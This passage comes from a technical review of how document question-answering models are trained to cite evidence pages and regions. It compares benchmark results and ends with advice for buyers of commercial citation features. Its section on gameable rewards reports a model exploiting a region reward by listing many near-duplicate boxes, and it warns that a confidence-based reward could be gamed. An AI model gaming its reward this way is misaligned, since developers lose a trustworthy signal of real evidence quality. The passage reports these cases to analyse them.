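Xiang and colleagues report results on MMLongBench-Doc after each stage of training. Coverage is the percentage of answerable questions for which the system chose every gold page.

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unanswerable questions (%) | Page F1 (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.5 | 25.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
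| After imitating examples | 50.3 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 62.4 |
| After the page reward | 51.5 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 65.5 |
| After the graph and answer reward | 52.9 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 64.6 |

Accuracy rose by 14.4 points overall. About 9 of those points come from unanswerable questions, which make up a fifth of the benchmark and have no gold page to cite. The system learned to refuse these questions, which is valuable but isn't evidence of better citations.

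Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.6 points but did not change page F1. Coverage rose by about two points, which means the system found all the evidence slightly more often, but it presumably also chose more wrong pages. The accuracy gain alone could be mistaken for an overall improvement in evidence.

Page F1 in this table measures the pages chosen in the first step, not the citations in the graph. Xiang and colleagues measured the graph's citations only after training, when their page F1 was 72.5%, compared with 72.2% for the chosen pages. The graph step therefore did little to remove wrong pages. Without a score from before training, we can't tell whether training improved the graph's citations.

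On questions with several gold pages, DocTrace had every gold page for only 46.5%. About 30% of its correct answers to these questions came with at least one gold page missing. Shortcuts, memory and repeated facts could all contribute to these answers.

Favouring recall has a drawback when the document doesn't contain the answer. DocTrace invented an answer to 28.8% of unanswerable questions when it selected one page, and to 39.7% when it selected two. The page reward may have made this worse, since accuracy on unanswerable questions fell by two points after that stage of training.

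### Locating before reasoning

*DocSeeker* (CVPR 2026) describes a model that takes the whole document as input and responds in a fixed order: it analyses the question, locates the evidence pages, reasons from them, and gives the answer with the page numbers. Its developers first trained it on worked examples, then used GRPO with a reward based on the format, the evidence pages and the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the worked examples. It received only the evidence pages and their page numbers, because this produced usable examples 67.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% when it received the full document. The drawback is that the section on locating evidence describes a search that never took place. The model trained on these examples learns what a written account of a successful search looks like, but it has to learn from the later reward how to skip 50 irrelevant pages.

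Naming the pages seems to make answers more accurate. With 6,300 training examples of each kind, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc was 33.8% with the full format, 30.4% with the same format minus page numbers, 31.3% with free-form reasoning, and 27.4% with short answers alone.

The developers also compared evidence with answers. Of 421 responses that earned at least half credit for the answer, 121 (29%) lacked full recall of the gold pages. The developers attribute these cases to the model's awareness of the whole document, but they report no test of that explanation. The count covers all 1,082 questions, so it may include correct refusals, which have no gold pages. The breakdown also measures evidence only by page, and a response can recall every gold page and still misread a table.

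*End-to-End Document Understanding via Chain-of-Reading* (2026) describes a similar approach, with 26,088 training examples in which locating the evidence comes before reasoning. Its main result is a 14.3% improvement in answers on MMLongBench-Doc, but that figure alone does not measure the quality of the citations.

### Following links between pages

*TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that moves through the document instead of ranking all its pages once. The software links each page to the next one and to pages with similar content. A language model splits the question into smaller queries, such as one for a division's revenue and one for its headcount.

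The search starts with the pages most similar to the query. A model judges whether each page it checks is relevant, and the system discards those that aren't. It saves each relevant page with a short analysis and adds the linked pages to the list of pages to check. A final model answers from the saved pages and analyses.

This can help when the wording of a question points to the wrong page. In one example, a question depends on a professor's sport. The professor is a long-distance runner, but the book uses a soccer team as a metaphor, which misleads a similarity search.

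He and colleagues tested the system on 2,054 multiple-choice questions about non-fiction books. They scored page retrieval as well as answers, and widened the search from a chapter to a book and then to the whole collection:

| Search covers | Correct answers (%) | Gold pages among the first ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One chapter | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| One book | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| The whole collection | 77.9 | 57.1 |

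Page recall fell by 26 points, but accuracy fell by only 7. A model can often pick the right answer option with only part of the evidence, even though He and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer without the books. An older system, MoLoRAG, found 51.1% of the gold pages in the whole collection and answered 57.6% of the questions correctly. TRACE beat it by 20 points in accuracy but only 6 in page recall, so most of the accuracy lead probably has another source, perhaps the saved analyses. Those analyses could be useful to a reader, but page scores don't measure whether they are accurate.

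### Choosing blocks or drawing boxes

In DocTrace, the model cites a block by its label and software looks up the coordinates, so the model can't swap the axes, use the wrong scale or draw a box around blank paper. It can still write a label that doesn't exist, but software can catch that.

The model can also choose the wrong block, such as the passage on page 6 in the running example. If the whole table on page 14 is one block, the system can't cite the southern division's row by mistake, but it can't point to the northern division's row either.

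*HierDoc* describes a model that also selects numbered blocks and is trained with one reward for pages and another for regions. A block counts as gold if its IoU with an annotator's box is at least 0.10, or if at least 80% of its area lies inside one. The revenue table would just qualify, since its IoU with a single row is 0.10. The region reward includes precision, so extra blocks lower it. A response with even one non-existent label can earn no more than 0.10 out of 1.

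Liu and colleagues tested how much of the problem with free boxes comes from their shape by replacing each box with the parser block that overlapped it most on the cited page. They compared this with the quotation method described earlier and with a search that used only the question and the model's answer. The table shows region recall on CiteVQA at an IoU of 0.5.

| Model | Boxes as drawn (%) | Boxes replaced by blocks (%) | Quotations (%) | Question and answer (%) |
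|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 39.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 42.8 |

Tidying the boxes helped, but it couldn't correct a wrong page number or a box in the wrong part of the page. The experiment doesn't test block labels directly, because no model was given labels to choose from. A fair comparison would give one model the same pages twice, asking for boxes in one run and labels in the other.

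As the last column shows, software given only the question and the finished answer found almost as much of the evidence as the model's own quotations did. A citation produced this way points to a passage that fits the answer, whether or not the model used it. The quotation method has a related weakness because its software matches every quotation to some block, so even an invented quotation leads to a plausible-looking region. Liu and colleagues suggest withholding the citation when the match is weak.

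Parsers also limit what a system can cite. Liu and colleagues' parser produced a matching block for 88.2% of the gold evidence. Most of the remaining evidence was inside a block of the wrong size, which a reader could still use.

### Rewards that models can game

*An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* reports a clear case of a model exploiting a region reward. Its developers gave 80% of the reward to the answer and 20% to the boxes. To score the boxes, they paired each gold box with at most one of the model's boxes, counted the pairs with an IoU above 0.5, and subtracted a penalty for surplus boxes. With one gold box and five near-copies of it, the match scores 1 and the penalty is 4 ÷ 5, leaving 0.2.

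When they removed the penalty, the model began listing large numbers of similar boxes:

| Measure | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Region score that counts only recall | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| Region score that also counts precision | 46.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct answers (%) | 76.0 | 34.6 |

A developer who tracked only the first score would have seen a 21-point improvement. The second score merges all the boxes, so exact copies wouldn't lower it, and the boxes must also have spread well beyond the evidence. Answers got worse because the lists grew so long that some responses never reached an answer.

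An IoU threshold gives little reward for one oversized box. DocScope's region score accepts such boxes, so using it as a reward without limiting box area would be risky.

Liu and colleagues avoided region labels altogether. Their reward multiplies two judgments by a model, one of the answer and one of the cited regions:

reward = (answer grade ÷ 5) × (relevance grade + coverage grade) ÷ 10

All three grades run from 0 to 5. A correct answer with useless citations earns 0, compared with at least 0.745 in DocTrace if the graph is well formed. But good citations also earn nothing when the answer is completely wrong, so the model learns little from questions it can't yet answer.

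This is one of the few studies to train on cited regions and report a joint score for answer and citation. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8, and the share of good answers that failed on their citations fell from 41.2% to 28.4%. But the training also made the model cite more regions. To check whether the extra citations were padding, Liu and colleagues used a different judge from the one in training and counted only answers whose citations that judge graded 4 or 5 for relevance. This score also rose, from 19.1 to 27.4. The extra citations thus seem to include useful evidence, although the result comes from a single training run and both judges are language models.

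A judge can also accept valid evidence that the annotators missed. *SER* (2026), a paper on video question answering, checks whether the region supports the answer and shows the object the model names, instead of measuring overlap with the annotated region. The same approach could work for documents that state a fact in more than one place.

*DocCogito* (2026) describes a more doubtful shortcut, a region reward based on the model's confidence in the type of region it names, such as "table" or "header". Confidence may correlate with correctness at first, but a model rewarded for confidence could learn to be confident whatever type it names, unless other parts of the reward prevent this.

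The rewards used to train DocTrace, DocSeeker, HierDoc and Liu and colleagues' model score answers and pages, blocks or regions, but none is described as comparing each stated fact with its source. A developer could add the fact judge described earlier to the reward, as long as a different judge does the final evaluation. The developer should also track the number of citations per answer and the area they cover, and read a sample of responses whose reward rose sharply.

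### Judging a commercial citation feature

A company that buys a document system usually can't see how its developer trained it, so it has to rely on the documentation and its own tests. It should first find out how the system produces citations. The model may write a page number itself or choose from numbered passages. Alternatively, software may look for a matching passage after the answer is finished, in which case the citation is a poor guide to what the system used.

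A guarantee that every citation is valid may mean only that the cited passage exists, as with DocTrace's block labels, and not that the passage supports the sentence citing it. If the system cites extracted text, the buyer should ask how it handles scanned pages and charts.

The buyer can answer much of this with a short trial. She could ask 30 questions about her own documents, including some where a neighbouring row or last year's column contains a figure easily mistaken for the right one, and open every citation. She should repeat the trial after each major update, because a new model can improve the answers without improving the citations.
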